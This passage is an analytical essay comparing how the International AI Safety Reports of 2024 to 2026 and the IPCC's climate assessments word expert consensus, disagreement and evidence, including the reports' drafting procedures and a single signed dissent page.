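# The International AI Safety Reports as a record of what AI experts agree on, 2024 to 2026

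## What the reports are and how they are written

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they could cause, and which methods exist for limiting that harm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, has chaired the series since the UK government commissioned it in November 2023. The main publications so far are an Interim Report in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 (the 2025 Report) and the second in February 2026 (the 2026 Report). Two shorter Key Updates came out in autumn 2025.

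The editions cover many of the same questions, so a reader can compare them to look for where experts came to agree or where the wording became more confident. The value of this comparison depends partly on who drafts the text, who can change it, and whose opinion it records.

### The Bletchley Park mandate

The series began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part, as did the European Union. On 2 November they agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the writers to summarising the best existing research and identifying where more was needed. They would do no new research and make no policy or regulatory recommendations.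 An Expert Advisory Panel with members from the participating countries would advise them, and the UK would provide a secretariat.

The Interim Report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), used a different name for its subject, general-purpose AI, and restricted the work to it. The report defined this as "AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks", and later editions keep essentially the same definition. It covers a chatbot that drafts letters, writes computer programs and answers chemistry questions, but not a program that only plays chess.

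In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the gathering of experts from 30 nations, the EU and the UN to sum up the evidence. The IPCC has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. The UK government also said the guiding principles of the series came from best practice at the IPCC and similar bodies, although the IPCC agrees its wording in a very different way.

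### The five publications

| Publication | Date | Summit | Writers named | Experts in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | 17 | 75 |
| 2025 Report | 29 January 2025 | Paris, February 2025 | 30 | 96 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | none | 18 | not stated |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | none | 13 | not stated |
| 2026 Report | February 2026 | India, 2026 | 33 | over 100 |

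(The writer counts leave out the Chair.)

Most of the people counted in the last column did not write any of the reports' text. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists the 2025 Report's 96 experts at the front: the Chair, 30 writers, 32 Senior Advisers and 33 members of the Expert Advisory Panel. The corresponding roles for the 2026 Report add up to 90 people, so "over 100" must include others, probably some of the outside reviewers.

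The writing team also changed a good deal for the 2026 Report. All 17 Interim Report writers had stayed on for the 2025 Report, with Sören Mindermann as scientific lead and Daniel Privitera as lead writer both times. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl then became lead writers, while Mindermann and Privitera advised the Chair during the planning. Only 13 of the 33 writers in 2026 had belonged to the 2025 writing group, though 23 of the 24 Senior Advisers had served the year before. Because so many writers changed, a new phrase in 2026 may reflect a new author as well as new evidence.

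The scope also changed. The 2025 Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage alongside more dramatic risks. The 2026 Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dropped those four topics and covered only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio gives two reasons in the foreword. Uncertainty is high in that area, so careful analysis is especially useful there, and a narrower report would complement the work of the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI. The record on the four dropped topics therefore ends in January 2025.

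The Key Updates are short reports, each on one subject, introduced because a yearly report proved too slow. In the foreword to the first, Bengio observed that AI can change significantly within months and sometimes weeks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). That update covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks (its date is from the Australian government's *First key update*, 2025). The second came six weeks later and covered technical safeguards and how companies and governments manage risk (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). Both focused on areas where much had changed since January 2025 and did not revisit every claim in the full report, so readers cannot tell from a topic's absence whether the experts had changed their minds about it.

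Nothing further seems to have come out since the 2026 Report. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a web page last revised on 1 June 2026, still described the November update as the second of two. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a third Key Update or of a plan for a third full edition.

On 1 July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This project is separate from the International AI Safety Report, though Bengio co-chairs the panel too, with Maria Ressa. The panel's remit is wider and includes human rights, culture, child safety and the economy.

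### From first draft to final wording

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules of procedure, which date from 1 February 2024. The rules give the Chair the final decision on the scope of each report, the membership of the writing group and the content, "including wording in the final version". The Chair also appoints the Senior Advisers, a group of established researchers who guide the writers. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Arvind Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu served in that role in 2025 and 2026.

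Under two of the rules, reports should state clearly where expert consensus exists and acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". The rules provide no scale or fixed vocabulary for describing either. The UK government wrote them for the first two publications and asked for a review before any more, but in July 2025 its summary page, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still presented them as the procedures for the series.

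In outline, members of the 2026 Report's writing team drafted their sections and sent early versions to outside specialists in each subject. The team then combined the sections into one draft and sent it to the Expert Advisory Panel, the Senior Advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair considered the comments and took them up "where appropriate", in the words of Bengio and colleagues, which means reviewers could not block a sentence they objected to.

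That also holds for the Expert Advisory Panel, although its members have government backing. Each participating country nominates one member, as do the EU, the UN and (since the 2025 Report) the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Under the 2024 rules, the Panel meets at least twice for each report, with Bengio as chair, and comments on drafts. It also helped shape the scope of the Interim Report, but its members do not write the text.

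The July 2025 membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes university professors, France's national coordinator for AI, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce and the chief technology officer of Sony. Members also agree to promote the findings in their own countries. The 2025 Report named 30 countries, and the 2026 Report names all of them except the United States.

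If the Panel cannot agree, the Chair and the secretariat first try to help the members reach agreement, and if that fails, the Chair decides. Members who still object to the near-final version may ask for a footnote or an appendix recording their view. The Interim Report has a page of these views at the back.

The secretariat is in the British government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and a few staff at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal, share the work. Under the 2024 rules, it advises the Chair on whom to recruit, convenes the Panel, collates the Panel's comments, coordinates the edits, and advises on how to make the text suitable for policymakers. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official web page for the 2025 Report, records an agreement that Britain would provide the secretariat until the participating countries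 found "a suitable long-term international home". A year later, the secretariat was still in the same institute.

Companies became involved only after the Interim Report, whose acknowledgements list five British organisations, including the AI Safety Institute, and three individual researchers, but no AI developer. The 2025 Report lists 14 companies among its reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The 2026 Report lists 18, including OpenAI for the first time, but no longer includes Zhipu.

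On the same web page, the UK government asserted that "there was no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 Report. Taken literally, that is too strong, because companies and government nominees commented on drafts and British officials coordinated edits. Under the rules, though, no company or government had to approve the text, and the scientists could reject any change that a company or government proposed. This helps readers who want to know what experts think, because no delegation could demand a weaker finding in return for its signature. It also means that no government has endorsed any particular sentence.

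### Whose views the text represents

Each edition carries a disclaimer about whose views it represents, and the wording changed in late 2025. The Interim Report, the 2025 Report and the First Key Update state that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments that supported the work. From the Second Key Update onward, the phrase is "does not necessarily represent". The older wording was odd because the next lines gave Bengio "ultimate responsibility" for a text that, according to the disclaimer, did not represent his views. The newer wording allows that he and the others may well agree with most of it.

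Under either wording, the text is a synthesis of published research, not a joint declaration, and the rules do not provide for a vote among the contributors. When the writers say that experts disagree about something, they are giving their own reading of the literature, after many other people have had a chance to correct it. That reading is valuable, but it is not a count of the views of the 75 or the 96 contributors, and a change of wording between editions does not show that a given number of people changed their minds.

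The mandate banned policy advice, and the ban has applied to every edition. All three main publications still have long chapters on managing risk, in which the writers describe the available measures and assess how well they work, but leave the choice among them to governments.

### The evidence dilemma

The 2025 and 2026 Reports centre on a problem they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain new abilities quickly, while evidence about the risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may entrench measures that do not work. If it waits for conclusive data, Bengio and colleagues write, it may leave society exposed to serious harm. The Reports respond by setting out what researchers know as concretely as possible and identifying the gaps in that knowledge.

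The writers finished the 2025 Report on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in late January, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a Chair's note at the front of the report. He wrote that one of the results was a breakthrough on a test that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote the risk assessments. He could not say how this affected the risks, because nobody outside OpenAI had yet seen how o3 performed in real use.

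In July 2026 the UN panel described the same difficulty in a press release quoted by Xinhua, warning that governments that wait for clear evidence may find they have missed their chance to respond. Bengio chairs both bodies, so this is hardly independent confirmation. The dilemma explains a good deal about how the editions read. The writers cannot wait for a question to be settled before they take it up, so they often describe a risk when the research on it is a handful of laboratory studies, and then describe it again a year later when the systems in those studies are already out of date.

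## How the climate panel's finding on human influence grew firmer

The IPCC has published six full assessments of climate science since 1990, and in each one it judges how far people have caused the recorded warming. The panel could not yet tell in 1990, but in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. These attribution statements show a scientific body growing more confident in public over three decades, which makes them a useful comparison for the AI series. But the sequence is less tidy than its key words suggest, because the panel changed the claim itself as well as its confidence in it.

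### The statements and the evidence behind them

The IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* of 1990 began by stating with certainty that human emissions were adding greenhouse gases to the air and that these gases would warm the Earth's surface. The panel was much less sure whether this effect had already shown up. Average surface temperature had risen by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century, roughly what climate models predicted, but natural variation in climate can be just as large. Natural variation might explain most of the rise, or it might have hidden an even bigger human effect. The panel thought that an unequivocal detection from observations was "not likely for a decade or more".

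The obstacles were mostly practical. According to *The Scientific Basis*, the physical science volume of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, climate models in 1990 were at an early stage and agreed only partly with observations. Researchers also knew too little about natural variability and had few long, reliable series of measurements.

By 1995 modellers had begun to include sulphate aerosols, tiny particles from burning fuel that cool the surface. They had also run models for many simulated centuries without outside influences on the climate, to learn how much temperature varies by itself. Some researchers had looked beyond the global average and compared the pattern of warming across regions, seasons and heights in the atmosphere with the pattern that models produced for greenhouse gases and aerosols together. The match improved over time, and the changes at different heights did not fit what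 the sun or volcanoes would cause.

The IPCC's 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* states that the balance of evidence suggests "a discernible human influence on global climate". Just before that, it cautions that estimates of the size of this influence were limited because the human signal was still emerging from the noise of natural variability. The summary defines detection as showing that a change is highly unusual in a statistical sense, and attribution as establishing what caused the change, which includes testing rival explanations.

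In 2001 the authors were willing to put a rough size on the human share. Most of the warming over the last 50 years, they concluded, was "likely" due to the increase in greenhouse gases. One of the methods they assessed, optimal fingerprinting, treats attribution as an estimation problem. In simplified form:

observed change = *a* × greenhouse pattern + *b* × aerosol pattern + *c* × natural pattern + internal variability

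Models supply the patterns, and researchers find the multipliers *a*, *b* and *c* that make these patterns match the observations. If *a* is clearly above zero, the greenhouse signal is present in the temperature record. If *a* is also close to 1, the models' estimate of the signal's size is about right.

The IPCC (2007) later summarised what such studies had found by 2001. A greenhouse signal was detectable whether or not researchers allowed for other influences. The sun and volcanoes might have contributed to the warming before 1950 but could not explain the later warming. Even if the models had understated natural variability by half, the human signal would probably still have been detectable. Large uncertainties remained about aerosols, the sun and volcanoes, which the 2001 statement expressly takes into account.

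IPCC (2007) raised the 2001 report's "likely" to "very likely" and described the change as an advance. It compared observed temperatures from 1906 to 2005 with 19 runs of five models that included only the sun and volcanoes, and with 58 runs of 14 models that also included human influences. Only the models with human influences reproduced the observed patterns of warming, and they could now do so for each of six continents. The chapter on attribution (IPCC (2007)) adds that the sun and volcanoes alone would probably have cooled the planet over the half-century covered by the finding.

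The 2013 assessment was firmer still. Carbon Brief's *How the AR6 WG1 summary for policymakers compares to its predecessor* quotes its finding that human influence was "extremely likely" to have been "the dominant cause of the observed warming since the mid-20th century". The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* uses no likelihood term: "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land." Ed Hawkins, an IPCC author, told reporters that this was a statement of fact.

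### How the claim changed

| Year | What the statement asserts | Cause named | Period | Wording | Defined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The effect is not yet detectable in observations | Enhanced greenhouse effect | Last 100 years | Detection "not likely for a decade or more" | None |
| 1995 | An influence exists | Humans | Last 100 years | "Balance of evidence suggests" | None |
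| 2001 | It caused most of the warming | Greenhouse gases | Last 50 years | "Likely" | 66–90% |
| 2007 | It caused most of the warming | Greenhouse gases | Since the mid-20th century | "Very likely" | Over 90% |
| 2013 | It was the dominant cause of the warming | Human influence | Since the mid-20th century | "Extremely likely" | 95–100% |
| 2021 | It has warmed atmosphere, ocean and land | Human influence | Not stated | "Unequivocal" | None (statement of fact) |

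Only the 2001 and 2007 findings can be compared almost directly. Their claim, cause and period are nearly identical, and their probability bands do not overlap. According to the footnotes reproduced by GreenFacts, in 2001 "likely" meant 66–90% and "very likely" meant 90–99%. In 2007 "very likely" meant more than 90%. An author who thought the finding 85% probable in 2001 would have had to raise that estimate to endorse the 2007 wording.

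The change from 2007 to 2013 is harder to interpret, because a judgement of 97% would fit both "very likely" on the 2007 scale and "extremely likely" on the 2013 scale. But "extremely likely" was already available in 2007, and the 2007 report used its counterpart, "extremely unlikely", for another finding in the same list, so the weaker wording of the main finding was evidently deliberate. The stated cause also changed, from greenhouse gases to human influence as a whole. This is if anything a more demanding claim, since people also emit aerosols, whose cooling offsets some of the greenhouse warming.

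The 2021 headline uses the firmest word in the series, "unequivocal", but gives neither a human share of the warming nor a starting date. In that respect it is closer to the 1995 statement than to the three in between. Mongabay's *IPCC Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) reported that the panel had already called the warming itself "unequivocal" in 2007, but the human cause only "very likely".

Confidence still grew, as simple logic shows. If people were the dominant cause of the warming, they must have caused some of it, so anyone who gave the 2013 claim a probability of at least 95% had to be at least as confident in the weaker claim that people had warmed the planet. But being certain that people caused some warming does not settle how much they caused.

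Comparing judgments that apply the same qualifying word to the same quantity can also show confidence falling. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the long-term warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the IPCC judged it likely to be between 2 and 4.5°C. In 2013 the IPCC was less sure of the lower end and widened the likely range to 1.5 to 4.5°C.

### Evidence, agreement and likelihood

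These comparisons are possible because the IPCC uses calibrated language, or fixed terms with defined meanings. Before 2010, its terms were easy to confuse because two different scales both looked like probabilities. A table published by the National Academies Press shows that in the older system, "very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, while "very likely" meant a probability above 90%. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) lists a clearer distinction between such measures among the aims of the new rules.

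The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the new rules in four pages. Writers first grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then grade agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both grades and has five levels, from very low to very high. No formula converts the grades into a confidence level, so two teams could give the same grades but choose different levels.

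Likelihood has its own scale, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). Writers use it only when they can estimate a probability from statistics, models or expert judgement. The bands now nest inside one another, so "likely" (66–100%) includes everything that is "very likely". Confidence no longer has numbers attached, and Mastrandrea and colleagues tell writers not to treat it as a probability.

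The choice of scale depends on how much the writers know:

- With robust evidence and high agreement, they give a level of confidence or a probability.
- With only one of the two, they do the same if they can, and otherwise report the two grades, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement".
- With limited evidence and low agreement, they report the grades and stop there.

Writers must not use "about as likely as not", which means 33–66%, to mean that they do not know. A probability without a stated level of confidence implies that confidence is high or very high. Where the evidence is overwhelming, writers may drop the qualifiers and state a finding as fact, as they did in 2021.

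In 2013 the panel used both scales to describe climate sensitivity. It judged a value above 6°C very unlikely, with medium confidence, and a value below 1°C extremely unlikely, with high confidence. The first term in each pair describes how probable the value is, and the second describes how solid the basis for that judgement is. When one finding depends on another, the note suggests judging cause and effect separately. For example, a team may be very sure what would happen if an ice sheet collapsed but quite unsure whether it will collapse.

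*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) explains "agreement" as the proportion of different lines of evidence, rather than of scientists, that support the same conclusion. It adds that the qualifiers record the collective judgement of a chapter's lead authors, not the views of every contributor or reviewer. In everyday use, though, an agreement statement describes how far experts agree on a claim. An evidence statement describes the amount and quality of evidence, and a likelihood statement describes how probable something is.

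Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that they can stay too close to the figures in earlier editions. Both habits could distort a long series of reports. The note suggests that each writer write down a private estimate before the discussion. It also requires the chapter to include a "traceable account" of how the team weighed the evidence, so that later readers can see why a grade changed.

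### Approval by governments

Scientists draft the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers, and government representatives then go through it line by line in a plenary session, proposing amendments and approving the text. The January 2001 session in Shanghai had 99 delegations. The session for the 2021 summary ran online for two weeks from 26 July, when the IPCC had 195 member governments, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Before that session, experts and governments had reviewed three drafts of the full report and sent more than 70,000 comments, according to Carbon Brief. The full report, which runs to roughly 3,000 pages, does not go through line-by-line approval.

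Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, has described how delegates in Madrid settled on the word "discernible" in the 1995 statement. The British delegate suggested it to Bert Bolin, then the IPCC's chair, who put forward the sentence containing it. The exhausted delegates applauded, and the Saudi delegation did not object. The finding rested on the pattern studies, but because tired negotiators chose the adjective, it would be unwise to read a precise degree of probability into it.

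Government approval does not always weaken the wording. In 2007 the delegates approved "very likely" for the human share of the warming, the same term used in the attribution chapter, which scientists wrote. Approval also gives a sentence political weight. In 2021 Hawkins could tell reporters that every government had agreed to "unequivocal", which nobody can say of any sentence in the AI series.

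### Whether the wording is too cautious

Two studies argue that the IPCC leans towards caution. If it habitually understates its findings, its wording will change later than the evidence does.

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons of projections with outcomes. The 2001 assessment, for example, had projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. They also interviewed ozone researchers and specialists on the West Antarctic ice sheet between 2008 and 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than the published ones. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency to understate change "erring on the side of least drama" and attribute it partly to scientific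 norms of restraint and partly to a fear of raising false alarms.

Their evidence has limits, some of which they acknowledge. They examined only a small share of the IPCC's projections, and several of the reviews used overlapping data. The 1990 assessment overestimated the temperature rise, while the later ones, taken together, were about right. Most importantly, the study concerns forecasts of future change, so it does not test whether "likely" in 2001 was too weak a word for the human share of past warming.

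Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted 3,191 calibrated terms in the physical science volume of the 2013 assessment, of which 1,979 expressed confidence and 1,212 likelihood. The average confidence was about medium, and the typical likelihood was "likely" or "unlikely". In the summaries and the main text of the chapters, the most certain grades never made up more than 8% of the total. They describe the tone as remarkably conservative, given how strong the scientific consensus on human-caused climate change is.

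The count is thorough, but it cannot show that any particular grade was too low. A volume full of "medium confidence" may accurately describe questions that scientists only partly understand. Breaking a finding into parts also increases the number of uncertain grades. The 2013 summary states as a fact that the net effect of all influences on the Earth's energy balance is warming, then grades ten separate influences, six of them at medium confidence or lower. The count also omits the best-established findings, because statements of fact carry no qualifier. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues want the IPCC to give such facts their own top category, which would allow them to be counted.

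No one seems to have published a direct rebuttal of either study. The closest is a review by Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, of a *New York Times* opinion article that made the broader claim that scientists had badly underestimated climate change. In that review, Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, replied that scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. Berg's reply counters the claim of widespread failure, but scientists could still have leaned modestly towards caution on particular subjects such as sea level.

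### A test for comparing statements

The climate case suggests that a change of wording between two editions shows a change in confidence only if the claim, its subject and the time frame stay the same. "Caused some of the warming" and "caused most of it" are different claims, and the same evidence can support them with different levels of confidence. Confidence can also vary by subject, as in 2007, when the IPCC was surer about the global average than about individual continents. The time frame matters because a finding about the past 50 years and a forecast for the next 50 call for different evidence. Even when the claims differ, a limited comparison is possible if one logically implies the other, as with the statements of 2013 and 2021.

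The second half of the test is to compare statements about evidence, agreement or likelihood only with statements of the same kind. Suppose one edition describes the evidence for some risk from AI as limited, and the next reports that experts disagree about that risk. Because one statement is about the research and the other is about experts' opinions, a reader can't tell from them whether the evidence grew or whether the risk came to look more or less probable.

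## How the editions word agreement and record dissent

Unlike the IPCC's reports, the International AI Safety Reports do not use calibrated language. They express evidence, agreement and likelihood in ordinary prose, so anyone comparing editions first has to work out which of these a sentence describes and, if it describes agreement, who agrees. The general passages at the front and back of each edition are a good place to start because they describe expert opinion as a whole.

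### From "still being forged" to "a high degree of convergence"

The Interim Report says in its introduction that a scientific consensus on the risks from advanced AI "is still being forged", and that in many cases it therefore puts forward no confident view. It offers a snapshot of scientific understanding and consensus, "or lack thereof". Bengio was blunter in his Chair's note at the end, writing that the field was "far from having a consensus view" on many important questions.

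Eight months later, the 2025 Report kept the passage almost word for word. It also kept a sentence that appears near the front and in the conclusion of both editions: "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". At the front, the 2025 Report added that "we" means the experts contributing to it.

A few phrases did change. The Interim Report's summary describes research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science", and the 2025 summary adds the qualifier "in many cases". A sentence in the Interim Report's conclusion invokes the precautionary principle and refers to an urgent need "to broker consensus". The 2025 version omits the principle and refers instead to an urgent need to work towards international agreement.

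The 2026 introduction and conclusion contain neither the "still being forged" passage nor the "We continue to disagree" sentence. In the introduction, Bengio and colleagues describe an uneven body of evidence instead of the unfinished consensus described in earlier editions. They call the evidence robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media. For risks that may come with future capabilities, it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. They give disagreement half a sentence in this introduction, writing that "contributors differ on some points" but share a belief in constructive and transparent scientific discussion.

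The conclusion of the 2026 Report is more specific. Bengio and colleagues write that contributors differ on how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become, and how adequate current safeguards and risk management will prove. But they report "a high degree of convergence" on core findings, and then make three statements: capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and current risk management techniques are improving but insufficient. The contributors thus agree mostly about the recent past and the present, and disagree about the future.

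The texts don't show that a consensus formed between 2024 and 2026. The earlier passage is about scientific consensus on the risks of advanced AI, while the later one is about agreement among the contributors to one report, and none of its three findings is about how large a risk is. Because both the claim and the group of people changed, the passages fail the test drawn from the climate assessments. Agreement about the recent past is also not new, since the Interim Report already claims in its introduction a "broad scientific consensus" that AI capabilities had progressed rapidly on many tasks in five years.

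### Three kinds of sentence

The International AI Safety Reports qualify particular findings mostly in one of three ways. They claim a consensus, report a split and give the positions, or describe the evidence without mentioning agreement.

| | Interim Report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus claimed | AI falls short of human-level reasoning ("general consensus") | How to judge the risks of openly released models ("high-level consensus") | The core findings ("high degree of convergence") |
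| Split reported with positions | Whether AI systems can ever be completely fair | Whether the gravest risks are decades away or only a few years | Whether new jobs will make up for those lost to automation |
| Evidence only | Bias in AI is a "well-evidenced" problem | Evidence on the reach of AI-assisted manipulation "remains limited" | Use of AI for manipulation is "documented but not yet widespread" |

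Several of the claims of consensus describe what AI systems could do at the time, and few are about how dangerous AI is. The Interim Report states that most experts agree that general-purpose AI could write short computer programs and solve textbook mathematics problems, but could not do household chores as a robot, reliably avoid false statements or develop entirely novel complex ideas. "Current" AI meant GPT-4 and Claude 3 in May 2024 and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the 2026 Report, so a later edition may give a different verdict only because the systems are new, without anyone having changed their mind about the old ones.

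Other consensus claims are about what researchers should study or how they should study it. The 2025 Report records a "broad consensus among researchers" that progress on six sets of questions would help, including how AI models work internally and how to assess their risks reliably. It also records a new "high-level consensus" that open-weight models, whose central components anyone can download, should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with what closed models and other technologies already make possible. Experts who accept this measure can still disagree about a particular release.

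The Interim Report describes a dispute over fairness in enough detail to show that the two sides disagree about whether limits proved in theory matter much in practice. Mathematical results suggest that, given reasonable assumptions, no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and some studies find that making a system fairer reduces its accuracy or privacy. Other researchers reply that a system can meet several definitions at once, at least to a greater extent than systems typically do, and that it can often treat groups more equally without a significant loss of accuracy.

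The editions give other disagreements less space. The Interim Report's conclusion states only that there is "no consensus among experts" about the likelihood or timing of the worst outcomes, which include mass unemployment and AI-enabled terrorism. The 2025 Report's conclusion reports that some experts think such risks are decades away, while others expect severe dangers to public safety within the next few years. The later wording is more useful, but it does not show that anyone's opinion had changed.

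Evidence statements are the easiest to follow over time when their subject stays the same. It stays nearly the same for fake content that harms individuals, such as voice-cloning scams and sexual deepfakes. The Interim Report's summary describes this harm as "relatively well-documented". The 2025 Report says that incident reports are common but reliable statistics on frequency "are still lacking". The 2026 Report covers a slightly wider subject, AI-generated content in crime, and describes such harms as "well-documented", with only limited systematic data on how common or severe they are. The finding hardly changes over these 21 months. The harm is real, but there isn't enough reliable data to quantify it. None of the three statements mentions whether experts agree, though much dispute seems unlikely.

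"Uncertain" and "unclear" fit none of the three kinds well. They can mean that all the experts are unsure, or that some are sure of one answer and others are sure of the opposite. The 2026 conclusion states that contributors "differ" on how adequate current safeguards will prove, and later that it "is unclear" whether those safeguards will work well enough for more capable systems. Someone who read only the later statement would not learn that the contributors disagree.

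### Counting the phrases

The table shows how often a few phrases appear in the executive summaries only, including their headings. The summary is six pages long in the Interim Report, ten in the 2025 Report and three in the 2026 Report.

| Phrase | Interim Report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consensus" | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| "experts disagree" | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| "some experts" | 4 | 1 | 0 |
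| "debated among researchers" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "economists disagree" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "evidence" (as a separate noun) | 3 | 14 | 6 |

The word "consensus" does not appear in the 2026 edition's summary, forewords, introduction or conclusion. "Evidence" occurs twice as often in the 2026 summary as in the Interim Report's summary, even though the Interim Report's is about twice as long.

In May 2024, Bengio wrote in his Chair's note that he expected the next report to be more explicit, in some cases, about how compelling particular pieces of research were, given their methods. He also wanted more nuanced and concise assessments of the science. The 2025 and 2026 Reports accordingly contain passages on evidence gaps, which describe what researchers don't yet know about a subject.

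The count is a weak measure, though. At the rate of the 2025 summary, a three-page text would contain "consensus" about once, so its absence from such a short summary is not remarkable. The Interim Report's summary uses the word four times, but only once to claim that a consensus exists (that the AI of the time could not cause a loss of control). It also uses the word to deny that there is a consensus on how to predict progress, to express a hope of moving closer to consensus, and to describe what the report covers. All three uses of "experts disagree" in 2025 are about the pace of progress. The rising count for "evidence" includes phrases such as "evidence dilemma", which do not indicate how well supported any finding is.

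Some differences come from layout. The hope for consensus was in the summary in 2024, but the 2025 edition moved it to a separate page at the front, which this count doesn't cover. The count also misses paraphrases. The 2025 summary describes expert opinion on loss of control as varying greatly and sets out three positions, but uses none of the listed phrases for disagreement.

When a consensus claim disappears between editions, the change can also mean different things. The Interim Report's introduction refers to a "broad scientific consensus" on rapid progress, while the 2025 introduction states only that capabilities have improved rapidly. In an IPCC report, a missing qualifier signals overwhelming evidence, but the AI series has no such rule. The writers may have thought the point too obvious to need support, or an editor may have wanted a shorter sentence.

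### The "Differing views" page

The Interim Report has one page, headed "Differing views", on which a contributor objects under his own name. It sits between the Chair's note and the glossary, and exists because the UK government's 2024 procedures let members of the Expert Advisory Panel, but not writers or Senior Advisers, record an objection that remained after Bengio had decided on the wording. Such a note did not oblige anyone to change the text.

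Only one of the 32 members, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, took up the offer, and he entered two notes. In the first, he objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He granted that the text describes the future of AI as not predetermined, but thought the language could suggest that the outlook for humanity is bleak whatever anyone does. He argued that this could undermine the report's impact on policymakers.

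In his second note, he asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, from a social as well as a technical point of view. He also wanted them to present the range of possible regulatory approaches alongside the technical remedies. He asked them to cover human rights assessments, which can reduce risks before anyone develops or deploys a system, and called their absence "a significant omission".

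The two notes are the only signed objections, and they concern tone and coverage rather than any finding. Seoighe did not argue that the writers had misjudged the evidence for any risk or misreported what researchers think. The contributors acknowledged in the same edition that they disagreed on major questions of capability and risk, but the body of the text records those disagreements without names.

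The 2025 Report partly addresses the complaint about tone, whether or not Seoighe prompted the changes. It adds a passage near the front saying that in most applications, most of the time, AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. In another new passage, it warns that uncertainty about the future "can evoke fatalism" and stresses that the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path they take.

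### Why the page disappeared

Neither the 2025 Report nor the 2026 Report has a "Differing views" page, and neither gives a reason. The option to include one was still open in 2025, because the UK government's web page for that edition states that the team developed it under the same principles and procedures.

Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), an article that draws on an interview with Seoighe, offers a partial explanation. Seoighe told the site that experts in Ireland had been particularly vocal about AI's effect on fundamental rights, that Ireland had flagged objections to earlier drafts, and that the team in the UK had addressed the point in later versions. He also said that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had joined the core writing group. The 2025 Report lists her as a Senior Adviser, a role she did not have in the Interim Report. If Seoighe's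 account is right, the page may have disappeared because the only person who had used it was satisfied with the changes.

That explanation is harder to extend to 2026. Bengio and colleagues narrowed that year's report to emerging risks and left broader concerns, including human rights, to other assessments such as the work of the UN's scientific panel. What Ireland had asked for in 2024 was therefore largely outside the report's scope, but the report records no objection from any member. Perhaps the members accepted the division of labour with the UN.

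The rules may also have changed, since the 2024 procedures were due for review before the 2026 Report. In July 2025 the UK government still stated on its summary page that the report could note dissenting views, and no revised procedures for the 2026 Report seem to be public. The 2026 Report describes the Panel's contribution as "technical feedback only". The phrase may mainly be meant to make clear that no government had endorsed a policy, but it leaves open whether members could still have an objection printed. The lack of a page recording dissent is therefore weak evidence of agreement. Panel members may have had no objections left, preferred not to object in public, or no longer had the option.

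### Whose agreement the text records
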